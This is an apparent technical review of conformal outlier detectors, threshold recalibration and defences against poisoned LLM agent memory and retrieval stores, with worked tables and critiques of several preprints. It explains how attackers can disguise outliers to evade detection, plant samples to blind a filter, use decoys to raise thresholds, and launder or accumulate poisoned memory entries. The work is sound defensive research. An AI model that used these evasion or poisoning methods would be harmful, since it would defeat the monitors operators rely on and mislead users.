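| 1 to 10 | ten outliers | 0 | 0.0007 | 72.2 | 64.0 at k = 10 |
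| 11 | outlier | 1 | 0.0013 | 38.7 | 58.2 |
| 12 | legitimate | 20 | 0.014 | 4.7 | 53.3 |
| 13 | outlier | 30 | 0.021 | 3.3 | 49.2 |

The remaining 51 inputs have lower e-values and don't qualify either. WARDEN admits the first ten outliers. It rejects the eleventh, although only one reserve sample scored as high.

The largest possible e-value is 72.2, because no p-value can be smaller than 1/1,501. If only eight inputs had scored above every score in the reserve, the eighth would have needed an e-value of 80, and none would have been admitted. The rule therefore admits at least nine inputs or none. The less extreme the inputs' scores are, the more inputs must qualify together for any to be admitted, as the next table shows. These figures follow from the preprint's formulas but do not appear in it.

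| Reserve samples scoring at least as high | e-value | Inputs that must reach this e-value together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 9 |
| 1 | 38.7 | 17 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 31 |
| 7 | 11.1 | 58 |
| 8 | just under 10 | more than the batch holds |

A filter this strict can fill a bank only when outliers arrive in bursts. If outliers make up 10% of the stream and arrive in random order, 19% of batches contain nine or more. At 5%, only 0.4% of batches do, and at 1%, almost none do. A bank that depends on rare, scattered outliers would stay empty. A larger reserve would help by allowing larger e-values, but it would have to contain about 17,000 samples for a single outlier to enter.

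### At most 0.62 wrong entries per batch

The certificate uses the lowest e-value that could ever be enough for admission. Since k can't exceed 64, every admitted input has an e-value of at least 1/δ, or 10. Solving 0.1 × p^(−0.9) ≥ 10 gives p ≤ 0.006, and a legitimate input has at most a 0.6% chance of a p-value that low. A batch contains at most 64 legitimate inputs, so the filter admits at most 0.38 of them on average.

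That average is again taken over all possible reserves. To allow for an unlucky one, Balachandran calculates an upper bound on the true share of legitimate inputs beyond the cutoff. If that share were more than 0.96%, a reserve of 1,500 would contain fewer than nine such inputs less than 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, the expected number of wrong admissions per batch is therefore at most 64 × 0.0096, or about 0.62.

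The main theorem extends this bound to the long run:

- Wrong entries accumulate at no more than 0.62 per batch on average.
- If the bank gains at least r entries per batch in total, its contaminated fraction eventually stays at or below 0.62/r.
- The bound on the share of new admissions that are wrong doesn't rise with the contaminated fraction.

The last point rules out the runaway feedback that occurs when a bank judges its own new entries.

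A corollary extends the same bounds to attackers who know the reserve, the code and the system's full history, and who can send any number of inputs with any embeddings they choose. The bounds hold as long as the operator collected the reserve before deployment and the legitimate inputs remain exchangeable with it. The attacker can influence how many inputs the rule admits, but can't change the 0.006 limit or the p-values of the wrong entries, which are legitimate inputs.

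### A limited count can still be a large fraction

The bound of 0.62 limits how many wrong entries arrive, but limiting the contaminated fraction also requires a steady supply of correctly admitted outliers. The table gives the highest long-run fraction the theorem allows, which is 0.62 divided by the sum of 0.62 and the number of outliers admitted per batch. The preprint gives the formula but not these values.

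| Contamination rate | Outliers per batch | Ceiling if all enter | Ceiling if half enter | Ceiling if a tenth enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

If no outliers enter, the theorem does not limit the fraction. An attacker can create this condition at will by sending nothing that looks extreme or by disguising every outlier. A 2,048-entry bank could then fill with legitimate inputs after about 3,300 batches without violating the bound.

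The e-BH guarantee doesn't prevent this either, because a batch with no admissions counts as having no wrong ones. Balachandran gives the example of a filter that rarely admits anything but is wrong whenever it does. A more concrete case is a company that scans its paperwork in batches of 64 nearly identical forms. About one batch in 190 will contain forms unusual enough to rank in the top eight against the reserve, and the rule will admit all 64. Every entry in the bank will then be wrong, even though the wrong share averaged over all batches is about 0.5%, well below the permitted 10%.

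Such cases are very rare when legitimate inputs arrive independently, because nine or more of them would have to look extreme in the same batch. The next table shows what happens if every batch contains a given number of outliers that score higher than everything in the reserve. These calculations aren't in the preprint, and they average over possible reserves.

| Extreme outliers in each batch | Batches in which anything enters | Wrong share of the new entries |
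|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 7 | 0.13% | 22% |
| 0 | about two in ten trillion | 100% |

With eight outliers, nothing enters until a ninth input, a legitimate one, also scores above the whole reserve. An attacker who holds back outliers can therefore raise the share of new entries that are wrong, but the entries arrive much more slowly. Sending more outliers doesn't help the attacker much. A batch with 30 extreme outliers lets in the most legitimate inputs, but that is only about 0.09 on average, and the batch also adds 30 correct entries.

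Balachandran found that 0.2% of about 400,000 admissions were wrong, compared with the 10% that e-BH permits. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes e-BH as often far stricter in practice than its target. The contaminated fraction never exceeded 0.111 in the original runs, while banks filled by quota from the same kinds of stream were more than 90% wrong.

The maximum of 0.111 is one wrong entry in nine, which is what the rule would produce in the smallest bank it can create. When Balachandran repeated the experiments with new random seeds, six of 3,840 runs ended above 0.111, all with fewer than ten entries in the bank. Two wrong entries among nine would give 0.222. These values don't contradict the theorem, which limits the fraction only in the long run, but operators can't rely on 0.111 as a maximum. The preprint describes 0.111 as far below the theoretical ceiling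 without calculating that ceiling. At a contamination rate of 10%, the ceiling would be 0.09 if every outlier entered, which is below 0.111.

### When the reserve is wrong

The certificate fails if legitimate inputs change after the operator collects the reserve. Newer legitimate inputs may then look extreme more often than the calculation allows, and more of them will enter the bank of outliers. Balachandran avoided this problem in the experiments by drawing the reserve from the same held-out data as the legitimate part of the stream. An operator who collects a reserve before deployment can't do that, so the measured fractions describe favourable conditions.

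Contamination of the reserve has the opposite effect. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that it usually makes conformal tests too cautious, so they miss outliers rather than raise extra false alarms. With WARDEN's settings, if eight of the 1,500 reserve samples score at least as high as a new outlier, the outlier's p-value is at least 9/1,501. This is just above the limit, so the outlier can never enter the bank. An attacker who can place eight extreme samples in the reserve before deployment can therefore keep the bank empty.

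WARDEN flags an input when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so 75 outliers in the reserve, or 5% of its samples, would keep it from flagging later outliers that score no higher than those 75. Bashari and colleagues propose inspecting a small number of the most suspicious reserve samples, such as 50, and removing the confirmed outliers. Removing every suspicious sample without inspection would be riskier, because it would also remove the unusual legitimate inputs that the p-values depend on.

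### A clean bank and no alarms

Balachandran tested the corollary by disguising outliers. The simulated attacker knew the embeddings, the reserve and the code, and moved each outlier a fraction of the way towards its nearest neighbour in the reserve. Each fraction was tested in 72 runs, all with bursty streams, covering 12 settings, contamination rates of 5% and 10%, and three random seeds.

| Fraction of the way moved | Outliers detected | Mean false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate in any run | Highest contaminated fraction, WARDEN | Contaminated fraction without the filter |
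|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 5.8% | 11.2% | 0.008 | 0.913 |
| 0.25 | 21.6% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 0.000 | 0.917 |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.000 | 0.920 |
| 0.75 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.000 | 0.923 |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.000 | 0.928 |

Once the disguise had removed the bursts of extreme outliers, legitimate inputs could not enter the bank either, so it was probably empty in most of these runs. The false-positive rate fell for the same reason. WARDEN raises an alarm when an input scores high against the reserve or is close to the bank of outliers, and an empty bank cannot trigger the second kind of alarm.

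This was a weak test of the certificate, because Balachandran counts an attacker's outliers as correct entries, whether or not they are disguised. An operator who monitored only the bank and the false-positive rate would have seen both improve while detection collapsed.

Once disguised outliers had moved at least three quarters of the way towards reserve samples, WARDEN flagged them less than a tenth as often as legitimate inputs. They were now so close to the reserve samples that they looked more normal than most genuine inputs. An alarm for inputs suspiciously close to a single reserve sample might catch them, although an attacker could respond by stopping at a typical distance. The theorem cited for Balachandran's claim that no method without labels can avoid this collapse sets an upper limit on the detection any such method can guarantee, 69% and 53% at these contamination rates. It doesn't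 show that a detection rate of 0.4% is unavoidable.

Balachandran acknowledges that the simulated attacker did not look for the best disguise and that attacks with altered images, texts or documents remain untested.

### Why banks of normal examples get no such certificate

According to the preprint's abstract, the filter removes runaway contamination "even adversarially", with no restriction to banks of outliers. But the proof doesn't cover banks of normal examples, where the attacker can make every wrong entry they supply look legitimate.

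If an operator admits an input to such a bank only when its p-value is at least 0.5, a batch of 54 legitimate inputs and ten well-disguised forgeries will add about 27 legitimate inputs and all ten forgeries, so 27% of the new entries will be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.9 could increase that share to 65%.

A conformal certificate for this bank would require a held-out sample of attacks that are exchangeable with future ones, so that the operator could calculate how rarely an attack looks normal. No sample collected in advance can meet this condition, because an attacker who knows the filter can send something different from anything in the sample.

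A fixed reserve still gives a bank of normal examples some protection by limiting where new entries can lie. Suppose the filter admits only inputs within a distance τ of a reserve sample, and the detector later accepts inputs within τ of a bank entry. Every accepted input then lies within 2τ of the reserve, however long the attack lasts. If new entries served as the reference for later ones, the attacker could extend the accepted region step by step. Even with a fixed reserve, the filter admits a forgery within τ of a genuine document in the reserve, and legitimate inputs that drift more than 2τ from the reserve will always trigger alarms.

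### The bank added no detection power

In Balachandran's experiments, the certified bank of outliers did not help detect anything. WARDEN divides a 10% false-positive budget equally between two alarms, one based on the reserve and one on the bank. Balachandran compared it with versions that used only the reserve alarm, in 3,840 runs with identical streams.

| Version | Mean detection rate | Mean false-positive rate |
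|---|---|---|
| Both alarms, 5% budget each | 62.6% | 5.7% |
| Reserve alarm only, 5% budget | 62.3% | not reported |
| Reserve alarm only, 10% budget | about 11 percentage points above WARDEN in the median run | 9.9% |

The bank alarm went off in only 18% of the runs, and the median gain from adding it was zero. Even when half of the inputs in the stream were outliers, the median gain was less than one percentage point. With the whole budget, the reserve alarm detected more outliers but also raised more false alarms, and the false-alarm rate exceeded 10% in 44% of the runs. The preprint also reports that WARDEN never loses AUROC relative to a detector without updates, but this is true by design because WARDEN ranks inputs without using the bank.

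An operator who only wants alarms can avoid the risk of a poisoned bank by not keeping one, at least with rescaled embeddings like those in these tests. A certified bank could still be useful as a collection of unusual cases for experts to examine or for a later detector to train on, but Balachandran tested neither use.

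## Setting alarm thresholds on a contaminated stream

A fixed clean reserve keeps attackers away from the reference scores, but it goes out of date as legitimate inputs drift. A threshold that once flagged 10% of legitimate inputs may later flag 20%. Balachandran's preprint proposes certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), which resets the threshold from recent unlabelled inputs. It also proves a limit on how many outliers any method without labels is guaranteed to catch.

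### How a fixed threshold goes stale

Balachandran used training data to set the detector's threshold for a 10% false positive rate. The detector then flagged 19.4% of new legitimate inputs. The rate ranged from about 13% to 22% across the four groups of encoders, and in some runs it reached 40%.

The "drift" in these tests comes from the difference between training data and held-out data, not from the passage of time. Balachandran rescaled the embeddings to vary equally in all directions on the training data, and held-out embeddings varied by different amounts. An operator could set aside a reserve of legitimate inputs and never train on them, although Balachandran writes that a real operator has only training data. A threshold set on held-out legitimate inputs gave a rate of 10.0%. The 19.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a properly collected reserve becomes outdated.

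Correcting the scores directly worked poorly. Shifting the old reserve to the new average closed none of the gap. Adjusting both the average and the variance closed about 75% of it when Balachandran supplied the true values, but only about 38% when the detector estimated them from the stream.

Collecting a fresh clean sample would solve the problem until the next change. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), a preprint, bounds the false-positive rate for a threshold set on m independent clean inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rate exceeds its target by no more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), which is 3.5 percentage points for 1,500 inputs and δ = 5%. According to the preprint, such a bound does not limit how many unsafe inputs the detector misses.

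Recent inputs from the live stream are easy to collect, but some of them are outliers. If a detector always flags the highest-scoring 10% of recent inputs, and 20% of those inputs are outliers that score above every legitimate input, half of the outliers pass. An attacker can send crude outliers as decoys to raise the threshold and let a subtler one through.

### CDC step by step

CDC leaves the outliers in the sample and changes the share of inputs it flags. It needs the old reserve, a window of n recent inputs and a confidence setting η.

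1. Compute each recent input's conformal p-value, its rank against the old reserve. If all inputs were legitimate and nothing had drifted, about half of the p-values would exceed 0.5. Outliers mostly have small p-values, so a shortage above 0.5 indicates contamination. The estimated contamination rate is 1 − (number of p-values above 0.5)/(n/2), a standard statistic known as Storey's estimator.
2. Add 2√(ln(2/η)/(2n)) to get an upper bound u on the contamination rate, and limit u to values between 0 and 1.
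3. Reduce the target share of flagged inputs from α to α(1 − u).
4. Subtract a sampling margin ε = √(ln(2/η)/(2n)) + 1/n, then set the threshold so that only the remaining share of the window scores above it.

The new threshold applies to the next batch, and the procedure repeats as the window moves. If the margin exceeds the target share, CDC flags nothing.

The table uses an invented window of 4,000 inputs, 200 of them outliers with p-values below 0.5. The target α is 10% and η is 5%. In the last column, drift has made legitimate inputs look more unusual, so only 42% of their p-values exceed 0.5.

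| | No drift | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| p-values above 0.5 | 1,900 | 1,596 |
| Estimated contamination rate | 5.0% | 20.2% |
| Upper bound u | 9.3% | 24.5% |
| Target share after correction | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Share flagged after the margin | 6.9% | 5.4% |

CDC misclassifies the drift as contamination and raises the threshold further. This reduces false alarms on legitimate inputs but misses more outliers.

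CDC suits loose false-positive targets better than strict ones because its margin shrinks only as the window grows. With 4,000 inputs, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. An operator who wanted a false-positive rate of 1% would get no alarms until the window held more than 18,000 inputs.

### Why the false-positive bound holds

Let π be the true contamination rate and f the false-positive rate at the new threshold. The proof assumes that the inputs in the window are independent draws from the current stream.

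1. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far shares in a random sample can differ from the true shares. Because of the margin ε, at most α(1 − u) of the whole stream scores above the threshold, with high probability.
2. Flagged legitimate inputs make up (1 − π)f of the stream. They are only part of what CDC flags, so (1 − π)f ≤ α(1 − u).
3. Dividing by 1 − π gives f ≤ α(1 − u)/(1 − π). If u is at least π, then f ≤ α.

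The proof assumes nothing about how outliers score, but it requires u to be at least the true contamination rate. An attacker can push u below that rate by sending inputs that look more normal than half of the reserve. In a window of 4,000 without drift, 400 such inputs would leave 2,200 p-values above 0.5. The estimate would then be negative, and CDC would set u to 0.

This attack achieves little, because the third step still limits the false-positive rate to α/(1 − π) when u = 0. For α = 10%, this limit is 10.5% at a contamination rate π of 5%, 11.1% at 10%, and 20% at 50%.

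Decoys that raise the threshold are more useful to an attacker. In the same window, 270 extremely unusual inputs would fill every place above the threshold. Any less extreme outlier in the next batch would then pass. The false-positive guarantee would still hold, because CDC would flag almost no legitimate inputs. However, the decoys could trigger hundreds of alarms on arrival, which a person might notice.

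### Choosing a maximum in advance

An operator can avoid the estimate by setting u to the highest contamination rate the system should tolerate. The bound then holds for every rate up to that maximum, whatever the outliers look like. If the operator chooses 10% and the true rate is 20%, the bound rises only to 11.3%.

Balachandran treats this version as the primary guarantee but tested only the version with an estimate. The estimate is valid on average when drift removes at least as many legitimate p-values from above 0.5 as outliers add there. Nobody can check this condition without labels. Even without drift, unlabelled data do not determine the contamination rate, as *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains for mixtures in general. If 60 of 100 forgeries have the same score distribution as legitimate invoices, the stream looks as if it contained only 40 forgeries. The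 contamination rate can be recovered if no part of the outliers is distributed like legitimate inputs, but attackers who mimic legitimate inputs deliberately violate that condition.

The correction also matters only when outliers are less likely than legitimate inputs to exceed the threshold. Otherwise, flagging the top 10% of the stream already keeps false positives at or below 10%, apart from sampling error. When the correction is needed, the estimate includes only the outliers with p-values below 0.5.

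A fixed maximum covers all of them and can allow more flags. In the drift example, a maximum of 10% would let CDC flag 6.8% of the window instead of 5.4%. The main risk is setting the maximum too low, but the false-positive rate then rises only slowly.

### Results and the problem of bursts

Balachandran reports results for 1,695 runs with contamination rates of up to 10% in which the old threshold gave a false-positive rate of at least 12%. In these runs, CDC's false-positive rate averaged 4.2% and reached at most 7.5%, below the 10% target. The preprint's claim that CDC "certifies" these runs refers to measured rates below 11%, a limit fixed before the tests.

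In the median run, CDC caught 67% as many outliers as a detector whose threshold was set from inputs labelled as legitimate. The figure was 78% for general-purpose image encoders, 68% for documents, 63% for trained image classifiers and 59% for text. When Balachandran repeated the tests with new random seeds, the overall median was 63% and the mean false-positive rate was 4.3%.

Much of the lost detection comes from flagging fewer inputs than the target false-positive rate allows. Removing the allowance for sampling error in the contamination estimate raised the median detection rate from 67% to 71%, and the mean false-positive rate was still only 4.5%. The preprint does not compare CDC with simpler remedies, such as setting the old threshold for a 5% false-positive rate and expecting the actual rate to be double that.

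CDC also has trouble when outliers are common, because it limits the total share of inputs it flags. With a window of 4,000 and no drift, it would flag about 6.4% of the stream at a contamination rate of 10%, so it could catch at most 64% of the outliers. At a contamination rate of 50%, it could catch about 5% of them. The reported results only cover contamination rates up to 10%.

In 840 of the runs, outliers arrived in bursts, which violates the proof's assumption of independent inputs. CDC still met the target every time, with a mean false-positive rate of 4.1%. Balachandran also proves a version for streams made of independent blocks, which treats a window as having only about as many observations as blocks. For a window of 4,000 and blocks of 100, the margin grows from 0.02 to about 0.4, four times the target, so this version of CDC would never raise an alarm. With the preprint's suggested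 settings, it would need a window of more than 80,000 inputs to flag anything. Balachandran calls the lack of a tighter bound the paper's main unresolved theoretical problem.

Runs of similar legitimate inputs are a form of dependence that could cause more false positives than bursts of outliers, since outliers push the threshold up. If one customer sends a thousand unusual invoices after a quiet week, many of them may trigger alarms because the threshold is based on a window with few invoices of that kind. Balachandran's tests used only bursts of outliers, so they did not cover this case.

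### Drift and disguise can look the same

Suppose 10% of the invoices in a reserve score above 0.18, but 145 of the next 1,000 do. Drift could explain the increase if suppliers had changed their layouts and all 145 invoices were legitimate. Forgery could also explain it. In that case, 950 of the invoices are legitimate, and 95 of those score above 0.18, as usual. The other 50 are forgeries that imitate unusual legitimate invoices, so their scores follow the same distribution as legitimate scores above 0.18. Both explanations predict the same unlabelled data.

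If drift explains the 145 invoices, a detector with a 10% false-positive limit may flag at most 100 of them. Without labels, the detector can't distinguish drift from forgery, so the same limit applies if some of the invoices are forged. The forgeries are spread among the 145 in the same way as the legitimate invoices, so flagging 100 invoices catches 69% of the forgeries (100/145) on average.

The same reasoning works for any contamination rate π and false-positive limit α. The high-scoring region contains a share α(1 − π) of the stream in legitimate inputs and π in outliers, and the detector may flag only α. The highest detection rate it can guarantee is therefore

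α/(π + α(1 − π)).

Balachandran's theorem adds that if a method keeps within the limit under drift with probability 95%, it must stay at or below this ceiling in the forgery case with probability at least 95%. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, had already noted that recalibration without labels cannot be reliable in general. Their method works for a specific model of drift and did well on natural changes in image data.

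The next table compares the ceiling with CDC. The two middle columns are not in the preprint. The fourth column applies CDC's formulas to the forgery case, with a window of 4,000 and α = 10%.

| Contamination rate | Ceiling, α = 10% | Ceiling, α = 1% | CDC in the forgery case | CDC in the tests, relative to a threshold set with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.917 | 0.503 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.690 | 0.168 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
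| 10% | 0.526 | 0.092 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The share of well-disguised outliers that a method without labels can guarantee to catch drops steeply as the operator tolerates fewer false positives. With a false-positive limit of 1% and a contamination rate of 5%, that share is at most about a sixth.

CDC's median of 67% at a contamination rate of 5% is close to the 69% ceiling only by coincidence, although this is the basis for the claim in the preprint's abstract that CDC approaches the ceiling. The outliers in the tests were easier to detect than those in the forgery case, and at 5% and 10% CDC's results were above the ceiling. In the forgery case, CDC would fall well short of it. Balachandran acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show CDC to be near-optimal on the test data.

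As Balachandran points out, flagging the top α of the stream without correction reaches the ceiling in the forgery case, given enough data. CDC catches less because it allows for contamination and sampling error. By the preprint's own definitions, the condition for a valid contamination estimate holds in this case, although Balachandran writes that it fails. The forgeries have p-values of about 0.1 or less, so none of them adds to the count of p-values above 0.5.

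How much the ceiling matters in practice depends on how closely real outliers resemble legitimate inputs, as with the total-variation limit for groups of documents. The theorem compares distributions of scores, so a detector that examined the full embeddings might find a difference that is not visible in the scores, unless the attacker had imitated legitimate embeddings too.

### What labels change

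Labelling a few invoices can distinguish forgery from drift. If a reviewer checked eight of the 145 invoices at random, they would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one forgery if forgery was the cause, and would find none if it was drift. If they found one, the operator could leave the threshold at 0.18 and catch all 50 forgeries, while still flagging the usual 10% of legitimate invoices. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a forgery.

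Labels also make it possible to limit missed outliers, which CDC can't do. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) has people label the inputs that the detector flags, plus a small random share of those it accepts. If reviewers see 2% of the accepted inputs and find three outliers among them, about 150 outliers have probably passed. The method adjusts the threshold so that an upper confidence bound on the share of missed outliers stays within a limit. (The paper calls this share the "false positive rate".)

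*ASAT* (2025) updates the scoring function as well as the threshold, with a guarantee that holds throughout deployment. The guarantee assumes the experts label correctly and the stream's statistics stay the same between restarts. An attacker who changes tactics violates the second assumption. *ASAT* suggests detecting such changes and restarting, which leaves the old threshold in place for a period. Learning is also slow when missed outliers are rare. If 20 outliers pass among 10,000 accepted inputs a day, reviewing 2% of the accepted inputs takes 200 checks a day and finds about one outlier every two and a half days.

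### When the clean sample is contaminated

An operator who replaces an old reserve with newer data may collect outliers along with the legitimate inputs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (ICML 2025) studies this problem for a fixed reserve. It finds that contamination makes conformal tests too cautious, assuming that the outliers are not adversarial and that legitimate inputs have not drifted.

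*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) explains why contamination can make alarms rarer, using particle-physics data in which signs of new particles leak into the background sample. If outliers tend to score higher than legitimate inputs, mixing them into the reserve makes every other input look more ordinary by comparison, which raises its p-value. This protection against false alarms can fail if the contamination is adversarial, if the outliers score low, or if they also influenced the training of the scoring function.

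The counting argument used for CDC bounds the false-positive rate in the first two cases. If the target rate is α and a share c of the reserve is contaminated, the actual rate cannot exceed α/(1 − c), apart from sampling error. With a 10% target and 5% contamination, the bound is 10.5%, even if an attacker chose the contaminating samples. The bound does not apply if the scoring function is corrupted.

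To recover the lost detection power, Bashari and colleagues have a person label the most suspicious samples. The next table shows how removing the confirmed outliers affects the false-positive rate, using an invented reserve of 1,500 samples and a target rate of 10%. The contaminated version of the reserve contains 75 outliers that score above every legitimate sample.

| Treatment of the reserve | 75 outliers in the reserve | No outliers in the reserve |
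|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 10% |
| Inspect the 50 highest-scoring samples and remove the outliers | 8.4% | 10% |
| Remove the 75 highest-scoring samples without inspection | 10% | 14.5% |

Removing samples without inspection gives the right rate only if the operator guesses the number of outliers correctly.

Wang's preprint *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) analyses this kind of trimming in general. If a share c of the samples is contaminated, and the filter keeps a share k of the clean samples and d of the contaminated ones, the contaminated share afterwards is cd/((1 − c)k + cd). A filter that keeps 95% of clean samples and 20% of contaminated ones reduces contamination from 5% to 1.1%. If it keeps clean and contaminated samples at the same rate, contamination stays at 5%. Trimming also distorts the clean scores unless the filter's choice is unrelated to the detector's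 score among legitimate inputs, so using the same score for filtering and detection, as in the last row of the table, is a poor choice. Wang's results do not cover attackers who know the filter or the sample.

*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the samples and adjusts the calculation for the contamination, as CDC does.

The work by Bashari and colleagues and CDC address different failures:

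| | Bashari and colleagues | CDC with an estimated rate | CDC with a fixed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated data | The reserve | Recent inputs | Recent inputs |
| Drift of legitimate inputs | Not allowed | Allowed between windows | Allowed between windows |
| Main assumption about outliers | Not adversarial | Few look very normal, or drift compensates for them | Their share stays below the maximum |
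| Labels | A small number, to recover detection | None | None |

An operator who can make 50 inspections could use them on either problem. If the reserve is recent but of uncertain quality, inspecting its most unusual samples restores lost detection. If it is clean but old, inspecting recent high-scoring inputs would show whether the stream has drifted or someone is attacking it.

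## Provenance, voting and audits after admission

Some poisoned entries will pass any admission filter, because a false entry can be identical to one that an honest user would write. An operator can still limit the harm by recording where each entry came from, preventing a few entries from deciding an answer, and tracing bad entries once harm appears. Most evidence on these defences concerns the retrieval stores of AI agents.

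### What a signature proves

SMSR, Sharma's proposed defence, signs every memory entry when the server stores it. The server uses a standard method, HMAC-SHA256, to compute a short code from the entry's text, the session identifier, the time and a secret key. When the agent searches its memory, the system recomputes the codes and ignores any entry whose code doesn't match. An attacker who can write to the database but lacks the key has at most a 2^−256 chance of guessing a valid code, provided that HMAC-SHA256 is as unpredictable as cryptographers believe. In tests on 15 questions about company policy, attackers who wrote directly to the database got the agent to give the false answer to 93–100% of the questions without the defence and to none with it.

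A valid code proves that the server stored this exact text in this session at this time, but not that the text is true. When a legitimate user submitted the false policies, the server signed them like any other entry, and attacks still succeeded on 93–100% of the questions.

An honest person or program can also write a false entry. Suppose an agent reads a web page with false bank details for a supplier and stores a summary. The code ties the summary to the agent's session, although the claim came from the page. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a June preprint, calls this laundering and tests it on eight language models. Laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored entries by their content. They succeeded 47% of the time against one that tracked how entries derived from each other, because summaries and the output of trusted tools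 hid the original source.

The preprint's own method sets an entry's authority by its origin when the entry is written, and rewriting the text doesn't raise that authority. No attack succeeded against this method, and legitimate actions succeeded as often as they did without a defence, although the test included only two kinds of legitimate action. A rule of this kind would probably also stop the agent from acting on a supplier's genuine change of bank details until someone with more authority confirmed it.

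A record of an entry's origin is useful even when it can't identify the entry as bad. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends keeping one so that a system can rank entries from untrusted sources lower or quarantine them. With that record, an operator could let text from the web inform answers but not trigger payments.

### Sampling the retrieved entries

SMSR has a second component for attackers who can obtain valid signatures. For each query, it proceeds as follows:

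1. Retrieve the m signed entries closest to the query (20 in the main setting).
2. Draw k of them at random (5) and have the agent answer from those alone.
3. Repeat with fresh draws until there are n answers (5).
4. Have a second language model judge each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and return an answer with the most common verdict.

If t of the m candidates are poisoned, the probability that one draw avoids them all is

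p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Sharma assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned entry in a draw always produces the malicious answer. The malicious answer then wins a majority only if at least three of the five draws contain poison. The certificate is the probability of that event, which the binomial formula gives. The preprint reports the bounds for up to three poisoned entries, and the other figures below follow from its formulas.

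| Poisoned entries among 20 candidates | Chance that one draw is clean | Bound on a malicious majority | Candidates needed for a bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 55% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 40% | 68.4% | 57 |
| 5 | 19% | 94.7% | 93 |

Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0% in 450 trials with one poisoned entry among 20 candidates. SMSR reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% when the agent itself wrote and signed the poisoned entry after a conversation with the attacker.

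The proof has a gap because it assumes an attack needs a majority of malicious answers, but the procedure returns the most common of three possible verdicts. Two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones when the fifth is neither. With one poisoned entry among 20, at least two of the five draws contain it 37% of the time, so the bound may fail if ties favour the attacker. The system could close this gap by answering only when more than half of the draws agree. In tests with a smaller store and paraphrased poison, the measured rate was slightly above the bound in all three settings (for example, 43.1% against 41.5%). Sharma attributes this to sampling error around a tight bound, which is plausible, but ties could also contribute.

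The judge is a larger problem because, in Sharma's formula, it receives only the question and an answer, which isn't enough to tell whether a company's expense limit is really $50,000. A judge given the true policy could discard false answers without any vote. Each test scenario came with a correct and a malicious answer, which a real operator wouldn't have. But counting identical answers works badly, because the clean draws produce many wordings of "I don't know" and split the vote. In one comparison on the same draws, the attack succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios when the system counted identical wordings and in 2 of 15 when it counted verdicts. A real system would have to group answers by meaning without being told which group is right.

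Sampling also works against a lone true entry as much as a lone false one. If only one of the 20 candidates contains the answer, it appears in three or more draws only 10.4% of the time. Sharma reports that accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but the store tested apparently had ten legitimate entries, so each draw covered half the memory. The defence also needs ten model calls per query instead of one. *The Price of Safety*, a September 2026 preprint, studies such drawbacks for memory defences in general.

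An uncertified method did at least as well as SMSR in Sharma's comparison. *A-MemGuard*, presented at ICML 2026, checks a memory against related ones and flags it if they lead to conflicting conclusions. Sharma tested a simplified version that compared the agent's answer with the model's answer without any memory, and used the second when they differed. The attack succeeded in 3.8% of trials, against 8.0% for SMSR. Without memory, the model had no information about the fictional company's policies, so this version would presumably have discarded true policies as well.

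### Poison that accumulates

SMSR's certificate applies to a single query at a single moment. If ten employees ask the same question and each has a 10.4% chance of getting a false answer, the most the bound allows, the chance that at least one of them gets it is about two in three. The number of poisoned entries can also grow while the attack lasts. The next table shows the effect for draws of ten entries from 100 candidates.

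| Poisoned entries among 100 | Chance that a draw of 10 avoids them all | Bound on a malicious majority in five draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.095 | 99% |

More draws help only if a single draw is more likely to be clean than contaminated. With five poisoned entries, 25 draws would lower the bound from 35% to about 20%, but with 10 or 20 poisoned entries, more draws would raise it.

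Sharma suggests limiting how many entries each user can write. A weekly limit restricts the rate but not the total, unless entries also expire. If an attacker has two accounts, each account can add one entry a week, and the memory keeps entries for ten weeks, the attacker can maintain 20 poisoned entries indefinitely. The operator has to choose the number of accounts, the write limit and the expiry period together, and the number of accounts is the hardest to control.

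*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested agents that work with health records and found that attacks became far less effective when the memory already held legitimate entries. But only legitimate entries close to the query have this effect.

### Answering from each passage separately

The idea of limiting each passage's influence predates agent memories. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A malicious passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The assumed attacker knows the whole system and the query, and can place up to k′ passages of any content among the k retrieved. Most of the tests used one malicious passage among ten.

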